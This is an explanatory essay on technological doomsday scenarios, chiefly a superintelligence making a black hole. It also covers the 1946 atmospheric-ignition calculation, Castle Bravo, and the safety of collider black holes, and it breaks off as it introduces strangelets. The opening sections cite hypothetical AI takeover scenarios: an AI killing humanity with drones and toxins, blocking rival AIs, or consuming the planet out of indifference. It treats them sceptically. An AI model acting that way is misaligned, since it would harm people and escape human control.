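# Black holes, vacuum decay and other ways advanced technology might end civilisation

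## The claim about a black hole and the ideas needed to judge it

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a future superintelligence, an intellect far beyond that of humans in nearly every field, could end human civilisation. It might do so directly or through technology that people do not yet have. In one version of the claim, the superintelligence creates a black hole, a region of space whose gravity is so strong that not even light can escape, and the black hole destroys the Earth.

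Fear of a technology that starts an unstoppable physical process is much older than the current debate about AI. Physicists who worked on the first atomic bombs wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Critics of particle colliders, which smash subatomic particles together, later worried about microscopic black holes. Other people have asked whether an experiment could push empty space into a lower-energy state, or whether a self-replicating machine or microbe could overrun the living world.

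No published work seems to explain how or why a superintelligence would destroy humanity with a black hole. The three nearest claims are more limited. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, said on the interview show Triggernometry (2026) that a superintelligence could come up with new physics, but he didn't name any. The mathematician Louis Crane conjectured that future civilisations will want to make black holes. Vidal (2009), in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*, explains that the purpose would be to produce energy or new universes, neither of which involves killing people. Some physicists have considered small black holes as a possible trigger for vacuum decay, the change of empty space mentioned above.

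Writers who collect scenarios of AI disaster mostly describe means other than a black hole. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several dozen scenarios, and its summary table of typical examples includes a wrong command to a robot army and an attack by an alien AI, but no black hole. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story of extinction in their book on superintelligence, and they list the speculative technologies of the story's final chapter in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The list includes artificial ribosomes, a nerve toxin that tiny drones could deliver, oceans boiled away as coolant and hydrogen lifted out of stars, but no black hole. These omissions are weak evidence about what could happen, but better evidence that nobody has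 yet made the case that AI could use a black hole. Turchin and Denkenberger think their catalogue probably misses some of the most serious risks.

The word "singularity" may have helped to join the two subjects. In physics, a singularity is a point where the equations stop making sense, such as the one general relativity predicts inside a black hole. The writer Vernor Vinge borrowed the term in 1993 for the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and the old ways of predicting events fail. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* traces his inspiration to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, and adds that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy with gravity. His use of the term doesn't imply any connection between machines and black holes.

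### Existential risk and superintelligence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he kept both parts but specified that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in *The Precipice* (2020) to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious way that potential could be destroyed.

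A superintelligence would arguably be intelligent life originating on Earth, so a machine that killed every human and kept running would not clearly meet the first half of Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Existential risk here therefore means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

A catastrophe is existential only if the loss is permanent. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe, but within a few centuries the population had recovered and gone on growing, so it was not an existential catastrophe. An explosion that flattened a continent would not be one either if the survivors could rebuild. A disaster can also be existential even if everyone lives. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that leaves for space, takes no interest in people, and only prevents them from building a rival or following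 it. Life on Earth might go on much as now, but humanity would have lost its future beyond the planet.

People use the term "existential risk" differently. Turchin and Denkenberger restrict their catalogue to human extinction or the end of civilisation. Yampolskiy, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, uses the term for the case where everyone is dead, and has separate labels for mass suffering and for the loss of meaning in life. A probability that one of them gives for "existential risk" is therefore not directly comparable with one from somebody who follows Bostrom's definition.

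Definitions of superintelligence differ less. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Yampolskiy requires superiority to all humans in all domains. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) also requires superiority in every cognitive domain, and gives abstract reasoning, working memory and processing speed as examples. The *Superintelligence FAQ* requires only a mind much more intelligent than any human.

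Physics and engineering are the domains that matter for making a black hole. Bostrom included them. The "cognitive superpowers" that *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) takes from his book include designing and modelling advanced technologies, as well as strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. But these are all defined as thinking abilities, and having them does not give a machine power stations or factories, or free it from the laws of nature. A superintelligence might acquire power stations and factories, but an argument that it will use them to make a black hole has to explain how.

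### What a black hole is

Throw a ball upwards and it falls back. Throw it fast enough, at about 11 kilometres per second from the Earth's surface if one ignores the air, and it never returns. Physicists call this the escape velocity. For a body of mass M and radius r it equals √(2GM/r), where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. If something squeezes the body without removing any mass, r falls and the escape velocity rises. At some radius it reaches c, the speed of light. Setting the two equal and solving for r gives

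r = 2GM/c²

This is the Schwarzschild radius, the radius within which a given mass must be squeezed to become a black hole. The argument from escape velocity uses Newton's physics, which does not really apply to light or to gravity this strong, but Einstein's general relativity gives the same formula. The surface at that radius is the event horizon, and nothing that crosses it, including light, can come back out.

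The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and a Schwarzschild radius of about 9 millimetres, so it would have to fit inside a ball smaller than a ping-pong ball to become a black hole. The Sun's Schwarzschild radius is about 3 kilometres.

A black hole's radius is proportional to its mass, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the density that matter must reach to form one rises as 1/M² as the mass M falls. Squeezed to its Schwarzschild radius, the Sun would be about 80 times as dense as an atomic nucleus, and the Earth would be about ten trillion times as dense as a nucleus. Small black holes are therefore much harder to make by squeezing than large ones. The known black holes that formed from collapsed stars all have more mass than the Sun. In those stars, the weight of the outer layers compressed the matter beneath, and nothing on Earth can squeeze matter to a comparable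 degree.

Outside a round body, the pull of its gravity depends only on its mass and the distance to its centre. A black hole therefore does not act like a drain that sucks in nearby objects and then more distant ones, as many people imagine. If the Sun became a black hole of the same mass, the Earth would freeze but stay in its orbit. If the Earth became one, it would be about the size of a marble, and the Moon would continue to orbit it. However, a falling object could then come within millimetres of the Earth's whole mass, where the pull would be enormous.

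The drain picture is even less accurate for a small hole. A black hole of a thousand tonnes has the same gravity as any other thousand tonnes. At a distance of one metre, it would pull on an object with about seven millionths of the force that the Earth exerts at its surface. The hole is more than half a million times smaller than a proton, and it has to come extremely close to matter to absorb it. A hole inside the Earth could in principle grow, particle by particle, but its rate of growth has to be calculated, and it may well vanish first.

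### Why small black holes are hot and brief

A black hole may vanish because of Hawking radiation. In 1974 the physicist Stephen Hawking combined quantum theory with the curved space around a black hole and calculated that the hole should glow like any warm object. The energy of the glow comes out of the hole's mass, so an isolated hole slowly shrinks. The radiation's typical wavelength is comparable to the hole's size, and shorter wavelengths carry more energy per particle. A smaller hole is therefore hotter, with a temperature inversely proportional to its mass.

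A black hole's lifetime is proportional to the cube of its mass, M. A hot surface radiates power in proportion to its area times the fourth power of its temperature. The horizon's area is proportional to M² and its temperature to 1/M, so the power is proportional to 1/M². The energy the black hole can radiate is proportional to M, and dividing that energy by the power gives the lifetime. A black hole with half the mass of another is therefore twice as hot, radiates four times as much power and lasts an eighth as long. As a black hole shrinks, it radiates more and more strongly, and it ends in a burst.

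| Mass | Schwarzschild radius | Temperature | Lifetime, counting only light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 3 km | 0.00000006 K | 2 × 10⁶⁷ years |
| The Earth | 9 mm | 0.02 K | 6 × 10⁵⁰ years |
| A billion tonnes | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m (about the size of a proton) | 10¹¹ K | 3 × 10¹² years |
| A thousand tonnes | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ m | 10¹⁷ K | 84 seconds |

The lifetimes in the table come from the simplest formula and are too long, because a black hole also emits other particles. The correction is large for small, hot holes, which can emit every known kind of particle. The thousand-tonne hole would last less than a second. Space is also full of faint radiation left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 K, and any hole colder than that takes in more energy than it gives out. A black hole with the mass of the Earth would therefore be growing very slowly at present, even with no matter falling into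 it.

A small black hole on Earth would be more like a bomb than a drain, because it would turn its entire mass into radiation in a short time. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a real black hole, since the known ones are far too cold for any telescope to detect it. Most physicists expect the prediction to hold because several independent derivations lead to it, which is a good reason for confidence, though weaker than a measurement. A safety argument that relies only on evaporation is therefore uncertain too.

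### Three questions for every scenario

With these ideas in hand one can ask of the black hole, and of any other technological doomsday, three things:

1. Do the laws of physics allow it?
2. Could an actor on Earth reach it, with energy, materials and precision that such an actor could really get?
3. Would someone cause it, by intent or by accident?

A scenario needs a yes to all three. In the language of probability,

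P(disaster) = P(physics allows it) × P(someone can reach it, if physics allows it) × P(someone causes it, if they can reach it)

and a very small number anywhere on the right keeps the result small, however large the others are.

Discussions of superintelligence often neglect physical limits. Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* criticises people who treat AI as magic for assuming it can do anything logically possible, including wiping out all biological life. Many logically possible things are physically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as worried as anyone, accept that physics constrains what a superintelligence could do. The one in their story pushes its technology close to the limits of physical possibility, which they consider easier to predict than which technologies it would use. Our knowledge of those limits is incomplete, so in some cases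 we can only give a probability that something is physically possible.

Physics clearly allows black holes, since they exist in space, but that tells us very little about whether anyone could make one here. General relativity allows the Earth to become a black hole if it is squeezed to a radius of about 9 millimetres, but no one knows how to do that. Greater intelligence could help by finding a method that needs less energy, if one exists, but not if every method needs more energy than the actor can collect.

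Turchin and Denkenberger start by dividing the possible causes of the disaster into "errors" and "terrors", meaning accidents and deliberate attempts to kill everyone. They add people who accept a small chance of catastrophe for profit or fame, such as a scientist with a risky experiment, and rivals who are pushed by a race into something none of them wants. An AI could act in any of these roles, or supply the means to a human who does. It could also cause a disaster without being hostile. Yampolskiy suggested on Triggernometry that a superintelligence might turn the planet into fuel because it wanted to travel and did not care who lived there, though he called his examples hypotheticals "not grounded in anything".

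A machine would have good reason not to make a black hole that would destroy the Earth, because it would lose any hardware it still had on the planet. It would make one only if it were already established elsewhere, indifferent to its own survival, or mistaken about what its experiment would do. A mistake is the hardest of these to rule out by considering motives, because an accident can happen without any motive. The people who built particle colliders do not want a catastrophe, for instance, so nearly all of the argument about colliders has been about the physics.

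## The 1946 calculation on igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a group of physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to study how an atomic bomb might work. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of the group, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a stronger weapon, the "Super", in which a fission explosion would heat a light fuel until its nuclei fused and released more energy. He asked whether the same heat could also fuse the nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If each fusion set off more fusions nearby, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

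Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases lose energy. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men talked at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that they needed more experiments. Compton later recalled that they also discussed the hydrogen in the oceans, according to Nautilus's *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, worked on the problem. He told the science writer John Horgan in a 1991 interview, included in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

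It is hard to tell how confident everyone was by the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* states that physicists already knew it was impossible, and Bethe said the thought never occurred to him at the test. But James Conant, one of the wartime project's leaders, wrote that the long white flash made him think for a moment that it had happened. Horgan published a comment with the interview from the historian Alex Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down how much concern had remained.

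Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with the Super, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was defending the Super at the time, so he had a reason to say this. But he was right that the evidence was thin. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists went ahead with Trinity on theory alone.

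### Energy gained and energy lost

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the best-known version of the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report (LA-602) from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. They compared how fast heated air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy. A reaction can spread only if the gain is faster than the loss in each newly heated region.

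For the gain, they calculated how much energy fusion would supply per second for each nitrogen nucleus:

gain = ½ N⟨σv⟩Q

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and Q is the energy one reaction releases. The cross section σ is the effective target area one nucleus presents to another. The brackets mean an average over the speeds at a given temperature, and the half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

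The air loses energy through its electrons. Air this hot is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons, and an electron gives off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects it. Air is transparent enough for these X-rays to carry their energy away. The nuclei keep passing energy to the electrons in collisions. The electrons settle at a lower temperature than the nuclei, where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and this balance determines the rate of loss.

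Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above one, the hot air cools and the reaction dies. At low temperatures it is enormous, because nuclei are all positively charged and repel each other too strongly to fuse. It shrinks as the temperature rises, since fusion speeds up more than radiation does. The lowest value they found was about 1.6, at a temperature just beyond 10 MeV. (Nuclear physicists often state temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV, or ten million electronvolts, corresponds to more than 100 billion kelvin.)

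The margin of 60 per cent, which the three called disquieting, applies only to air far hotter than a bomb could make it. Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, so the dangerous temperature is about a hundred thousand times higher.

A bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume. Much of the energy of nitrogen fusion goes into alpha particles, which are fast helium nuclei that travel about 57 metres through air before they collide with a nucleus. In a smaller hot region, they would mostly escape and take their energy with them. Heating just the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take about 18,000 megatons, the energy of 18 billion tonnes of TNT. Trinity released about 20 kilotons, nearly a million times less. The three also estimated that at most about one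 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this heating.

The shortage of energy does not rule out every reaction, though. Two nitrogen nuclei can also turn into carbon and oxygen, which are heavier than alpha particles and stop within about 7 metres. By the same arithmetic, a sphere of that size would need only about 30 megatons, and the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb in 1961. In this case the safety factor protects the air, and it is larger because the reaction releases less energy.

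A much bigger fireball would lose even more energy, because X-rays crossing it would strike hot electrons on the way out and take more energy from them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that this effect would make a chain reaction impossible even with a bomb big enough to reach the dangerous temperature.

### Pessimistic assumptions and remaining doubts

Because the three had so little data, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, the most that any likely nitrogen reaction could supply. They set the cross section at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which assumes that nuclei react every time they touch. In one version of the calculation they kept this value even for slow nuclei, which would normally repel each other before touching. They also assumed that the products of each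 reaction deposited their energy where it occurred and heated other nuclei before any electrons, and they left out several ways a bomb would waste its energy.

The assumption about the cross section mattered most, and experimenters could check it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for such measurements in the early 1950s. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than assumed in the 1946 report. One of the experimenters, Alexander Zucker, said that for security reasons nobody had told the team directly why the data were wanted.

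Bethe's article gave a separate argument that does not depend on how air behaves at 100 billion kelvin. The centre of an ordinary star is about twenty times as hot as the air near a bomb. Even there, the most important reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel, which Bethe reckoned was at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion. Stars keep burning because their radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small hot region in air or water loses its heat almost at once. Bethe thought the extrapolation was safe because it went towards lower energies than those used in laboratories, where the theory had a good record. The main danger he saw was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually easily, but he wrote that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten too weak.

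Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report less confidently, allowing a remote chance that some "less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. They also warned that even if a reaction died out within a few hundred metres, the shock and radioactive contamination might still be catastrophic worldwide. They thought further work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

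Wellerstein writes that in 1951, before the first full hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to repeat the calculation from first principles. The group improved the method and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that making the oceans burn would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains, and a bomb hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than any ever tested. The answer to the first of the three questions, whether physics allows atmospheric ignition, is therefore no, and the evidence for that answer is much better now than it was at Trinity.

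### The "three in a million" figure

Popular accounts often put the odds of ignition before Trinity at three in a million. The number comes from an interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck for *American Weekly* in 1959. In the usual version, three in a million was the highest risk he would accept, and calculation then showed the real risk to be slightly less. Horgan gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that. Either way, the figure is Buck's report of what Compton remembered fourteen years after the test.

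The physicist H. C. Dudley drew new attention to the interview in his 1975 *Bulletin* article "The Ultimate Catastrophe". Bethe replied that there had been "no chance whatever" of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. He later told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones.

The number is also doubtful because neither the 1946 report nor Bethe's article contains a probability. Both compare physical quantities. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60 per cent if the assumptions hold. To get a probability of disaster from it, someone would have to estimate how likely the assumptions are to be wrong, and by how much. Compton may have privately guessed at this, but no known calculation produces his figure.

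Bethe's certainty was partly a judgement too. When he testified to the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee soon after the war, Time quoted him as calling ignition "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than his later "no chance whatever". Thirty years of measurements and much larger explosions justified some of his added confidence.

If Compton really did set a limit of three in a million, it was not obviously cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size would mean an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations.

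### Castle Bravo and the reliability of calculations

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released 15 megatons, roughly twice what its designers had predicted, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as useless, although fast neutrons can make tritium from it too.

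Bates and Chadwick, two Los Alamos scientists, now say this is false. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), they report that lithium-7 plays only a minor part in the explosion in modern computer simulations, and that colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. They suspect another fault in the designers' calculations, perhaps in the modelling of matter under extreme pressure, but think the real reason may never be fully understood. They cite an internal laboratory report for the details, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

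Even so, the designers' knowledge of lithium-7 was poor. A paper published on the day of the test estimated tritium production from one lithium-7 channel at about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had a figure close to today's. On this evidence, the underestimate did not cause the surprise.

Toby Ord uses the traditional story in an argument about risk in *The Precipice*. He compares the two calculations and observes that the weapons scientists got one right and one wrong. He argues that people with this record should not have staked humanity's future on their calculations, though he does not infer that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50 per cent.

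Two cases are far too few to measure a failure rate. Suppose someone starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After one success and one failure, there is still a 95 per cent probability that the true rate lies anywhere between about 9 and 91 per cent. Even that assumes the two cases are a fair sample. People remember Bravo because it went wrong, and a proper count would include all the other predictions that weapons scientists made, most of which nobody retells.

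The two calculations also had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate estimate of its yield, so their figure could be too high or too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know whether ignition was possible, and they deliberately chose assumptions that overstated the danger. An error in their work would not by itself have meant that ignition was likely, because a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion.

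The correction by Bates and Chadwick weakens the comparison further. An overlooked reaction is the kind of mistake that could have invalidated the 1946 report, which depends on having considered every reaction that matters. If Bravo's designers were wrong about something else, their mistake is less relevant to igniting the air. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) himself advises readers to take hints from the bomb's history without treating it as a map.

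Bravo still supports a more modest version of his point. Leading experts with strong reasons to get the answer right were wrong by a factor of two, and seventy years later their successors cannot explain why. If the assumptions at 10 MeV had been realistic instead of pessimistic, an error of that size in the gains or losses would have eliminated the margin of 1.6 there. At the temperatures that bombs produce in air, the same error would have made no practical difference.

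## Black holes and strange matter from particle colliders

Particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any machine can supply. If collisions like these could destroy a planet or a star, many should already be gone. This cosmic-ray argument gives physicists who assess particle colliders an advantage over those who studied atmospheric ignition in 1946, who had almost no measurements of the reaction they feared. Much of the dispute about collider safety concerns how closely the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones.

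The dispute began over two particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The main fear was that it would produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, started up in 2008 and mostly collides protons. The main fear there was that it would produce microscopic black holes.

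### Why ordinary gravity is too weak

The LHC now collides protons with a total energy of 13.6 trillion electronvolts (TeV). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which CERN commissioned before the machine started, compares the energy of one collision to that of two colliding mosquitoes. The collision is unusual because its energy is concentrated in a very small space, but forming a black hole would require a far smaller one.

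To form a black hole, the energy has to fit inside its own Schwarzschild radius. For 14 TeV, the LHC's design energy, that radius is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ metres. But in quantum theory every particle has a wavelength, and it can't be confined to a space much smaller than that. At 14 TeV the wavelength is about 10⁻²⁰ metres, which is too large by a factor of more than 10²⁹. Raising the energy enlarges the Schwarzschild radius and shortens the wavelength, until the two are equal at about 10¹⁶ TeV. This is the Planck energy, the energy per particle at which gravity and quantum effects become equally important, and the LHC falls short of it by a factor of nearly 10¹⁵. Ellis and colleagues conclude that, under general relativity, the LHC has no chance of making a black hole.

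In the late 1990s, however, some physicists proposed that gravity is much stronger at short distances. In their theories space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, and gravity spreads into them while matter and light do not. With n extra dimensions, the force between two close particles grows as 1/r²⁺ⁿ as the distance r shrinks, instead of the usual 1/r². Gravity then becomes strong at some energy M_D, well below the usual Planck energy M₄:

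(M₄/M_D)² ≈ (R × M_D)ⁿ

R is the size of the extra dimensions, and the formula treats lengths as inverse energies, so 1/TeV is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres. (By convention, M₄ here is about a fifth of 10¹⁹ GeV.) For M_D to be 1 TeV, the extra dimensions would have to be about half a millimetre in size if there were two of them, about 4 nanometres if there were three, and about the size of an atomic nucleus if there were seven. A single extra dimension could have the same effect if it were strongly curved, or "warped".

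If one of these theories is right and M_D is only a few TeV, the LHC could make black holes. Nobody has found evidence for extra dimensions, but physicists took the possibility seriously enough to plan searches for these black holes and to ask what would happen if they found one.

### From evaporation to cosmic rays

Any black hole made in a collider is expected to evaporate. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) puts its natural lifetime at about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, too short for it to reach the wall of a detector.

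The prediction that microscopic black holes made in a collider would evaporate relies on Hawking radiation, which no one has yet observed. Giddings and Mangano acknowledge that Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that apparently don't hold, although later derivations avoid them. They also give a more general reason to expect decay. In quantum theory, a heavy object decays unless some conserved quantity prevents it. An electron is stable because no lighter particle can carry away its charge. Ordinary particles could carry away every conserved quantity of a black hole formed from two quarks, so the black hole should be able to decay into them.

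If both arguments are wrong and the holes are stable, the next argument for safety comes from cosmic rays. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so most of its energy goes into the forward motion of the debris. To match an LHC collision of total energy E, a cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of about E²/2m, where m is the rest energy of the proton it hits. For 14 TeV this is about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and astronomers have recorded cosmic rays of about 10²⁰ electronvolts.

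Ellis and colleagues estimated the number of natural collisions. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the planet's whole surface and its 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10²² hits. They expected each of the LHC's two largest detectors to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned lifetime, so the Earth has been through the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The Sun has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹.

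These counts alone do not show that colliders are safe, because the products of the two kinds of collision move at different speeds. LHC protons collide head-on with opposite momentum, so a heavy object they produce could be almost at rest. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving in the ray's direction. If it had a mass of 14 TeV, its speed would be within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light, and it might pass through the Earth in a fraction of a second. The Earth could therefore have survived many of these fast black holes even if a slow one would be dangerous.

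Electric charge removes part of this difficulty. Quarks are charged, so many of the holes they form would be charged too, and matter slows fast charged objects in a well-understood way. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop singly charged holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop ones well above 100 TeV. If such holes form, both bodies would by now contain huge numbers of them, with no visible effect.

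The only exception to this argument is a hole that is both stable and neutral. That combination is odd because the process that would neutralise a hole relies on much the same quantum physics as Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one works without the other. They still considered the case, and estimated that a neutral hole, which interacts only through gravity, would have to pass through about 3 million kilometres of matter as dense as the Earth to slow down, so neither the Earth nor the Sun could stop it.

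### White dwarfs and neutron stars

Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for denser targets. A white dwarf, the remnant of a burnt-out star, packs roughly the Sun's mass into a ball the size of the Earth. A neutron star is denser, with more than the Sun's mass in a ball about 20 kilometres across. If cosmic rays can make stable black holes, dense stars should trap some of them, and the holes should then consume the stars.

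A trapped hole would grow in two stages. At first it is much smaller than an atom, and it must overcome the electrical forces holding a nucleus in place to swallow it. Once its gravity can capture matter from farther away than the width of an atom, the surrounding matter flows in like a fluid, at a rate that depends on the matter's density and speed of sound. The strong short-range gravity acts only over distances comparable to the size of the extra dimensions. If there are more extra dimensions, each is smaller, so ordinary weak gravity takes over earlier and the hole grows more slowly.

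Wherever they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star:

| Extra dimensions | Time to consume the Earth, at the fastest | White dwarf, at the slowest | Neutron star, at the slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (warped, as large as experiments allow) | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years, including the wait for a hole | about 50 years |
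| 2 | tens of thousands of years | under 1,000 years | about 50 years |
| 3 | 6 billion to more than 80 billion years | 80 million years | about 50 years |
| 4 to 7 | more than 100 billion years | the heaviest holes might pass through | 10 million years |

The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within about 5 billion years, so the cases that matter are the ones with one or two extra dimensions. (The mere fact that the Earth has survived since the LHC started is almost worthless as evidence here, because even the fastest growth in the table takes tens of thousands of years.)

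In both cases white dwarfs would stop the holes. A line through the centre of a white dwarf with the Sun's mass passes through 13 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre. Stopping the heaviest hole the LHC could make would take at most 0.7 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre with one extra dimension and 6.5 × 10¹⁵ with two. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 holes in ten million years, even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, which is a pessimistic assumption because an iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons.

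White dwarfs with strong magnetic fields can't be used as evidence, because the field drains energy from cosmic rays before they arrive. Giddings and Mangano listed eight known white dwarfs that are heavy enough and weakly magnetic, with estimated ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. The mass of the oldest is disputed, but three others are at least about a billion years old. One such star is enough for the argument, because it should not have lasted more than a few thousand years if cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes.

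The comparison between the Earth and the stars also depends less on the details than the table suggests. The same formula describes a hole's slow final growth in both, and by that formula the growth is about 19,000 times slower in the Earth. If holes of this kind exist, a white dwarf that has survived for a billion years would imply that the Earth could survive for trillions.

For four or more extra dimensions, the evidence has to come from neutron stars and is weaker. Their magnetic fields are so strong that Giddings and Mangano had to rely on cosmic rays striking a companion star and producing neutral black holes that fly on into the neutron star. The number of such holes drops sharply if the highest-energy cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei. But the safety case does not depend on this evidence, because with that many dimensions a hole would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before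 the Sun dies.

### Searches, and larger colliders

The LHC's two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, have looked for black holes for more than a decade without finding any. A hole well above the minimum mass should evaporate into a spray of many energetic particles. In *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons*, the CMS Collaboration (2026) looked for such sprays in 13 TeV collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018 and excluded holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 TeV, depending on the model.

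A hole close to the minimum mass should instead break into just two particles. In *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) searched data from 2022 to 2024 for pairs consisting of an electron or a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and a jet, the narrow spray a quark leaves behind. The collisions were at 13.6 TeV, which should produce about ten times as many of the heaviest holes as 13 TeV. In the highest energy range, ATLAS expected about 1.5 electron events and 3.1 muon events from ordinary processes, and found one and three. None was above 5.5 TeV, whereas holes should mostly have appeared above 6 TeV. The result excludes minimum masses below 8.6 to 9.4 TeV for two to six flat extra dimensions, and below 7.2 TeV for a warped one.

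These exclusions are at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that if holes of the excluded masses existed as the models describe, a result this empty would occur less than one time in twenty. They increasingly limit the possibilities for the LHC to make a hole of any sort, but they are less informative about the dangerous sort because both searches look for decay products. A stable neutral hole would carry its energy out of the detector unseen. CMS did test a model in which the hole leaves a stable remnant, but the limits were weaker because less of the energy was visible.

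A larger collider would need its own analysis. A cosmic ray needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts to match the collision energy of a 100 TeV collider. On the approximate spectrum Giddings and Mangano use, such rays are more than two thousand times rarer than those that match the LHC. Heavier holes are also harder to stop. With two extra dimensions, stopping a 14 TeV hole takes ten times as much matter as stopping a 7 TeV one, and the white-dwarf calculation only covers masses up to 14 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider, with an improved estimate of how many holes the Earth would trap and some new astrophysical sources. They ruled out stable charged holes, which were already easier to rule out at the LHC.

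### Strangelets

The protons and neutrons in ordinary matter consist of up and down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier, and the known particles that contain them usually decay within about a nanosecond. Some theorists have speculated that a large lump with roughly equal numbers of all three kinds of quark would be more stable than an ordinary nucleus. A small lump like this is called a strangelet, and if it could absorb nuclei and convert them, it might keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

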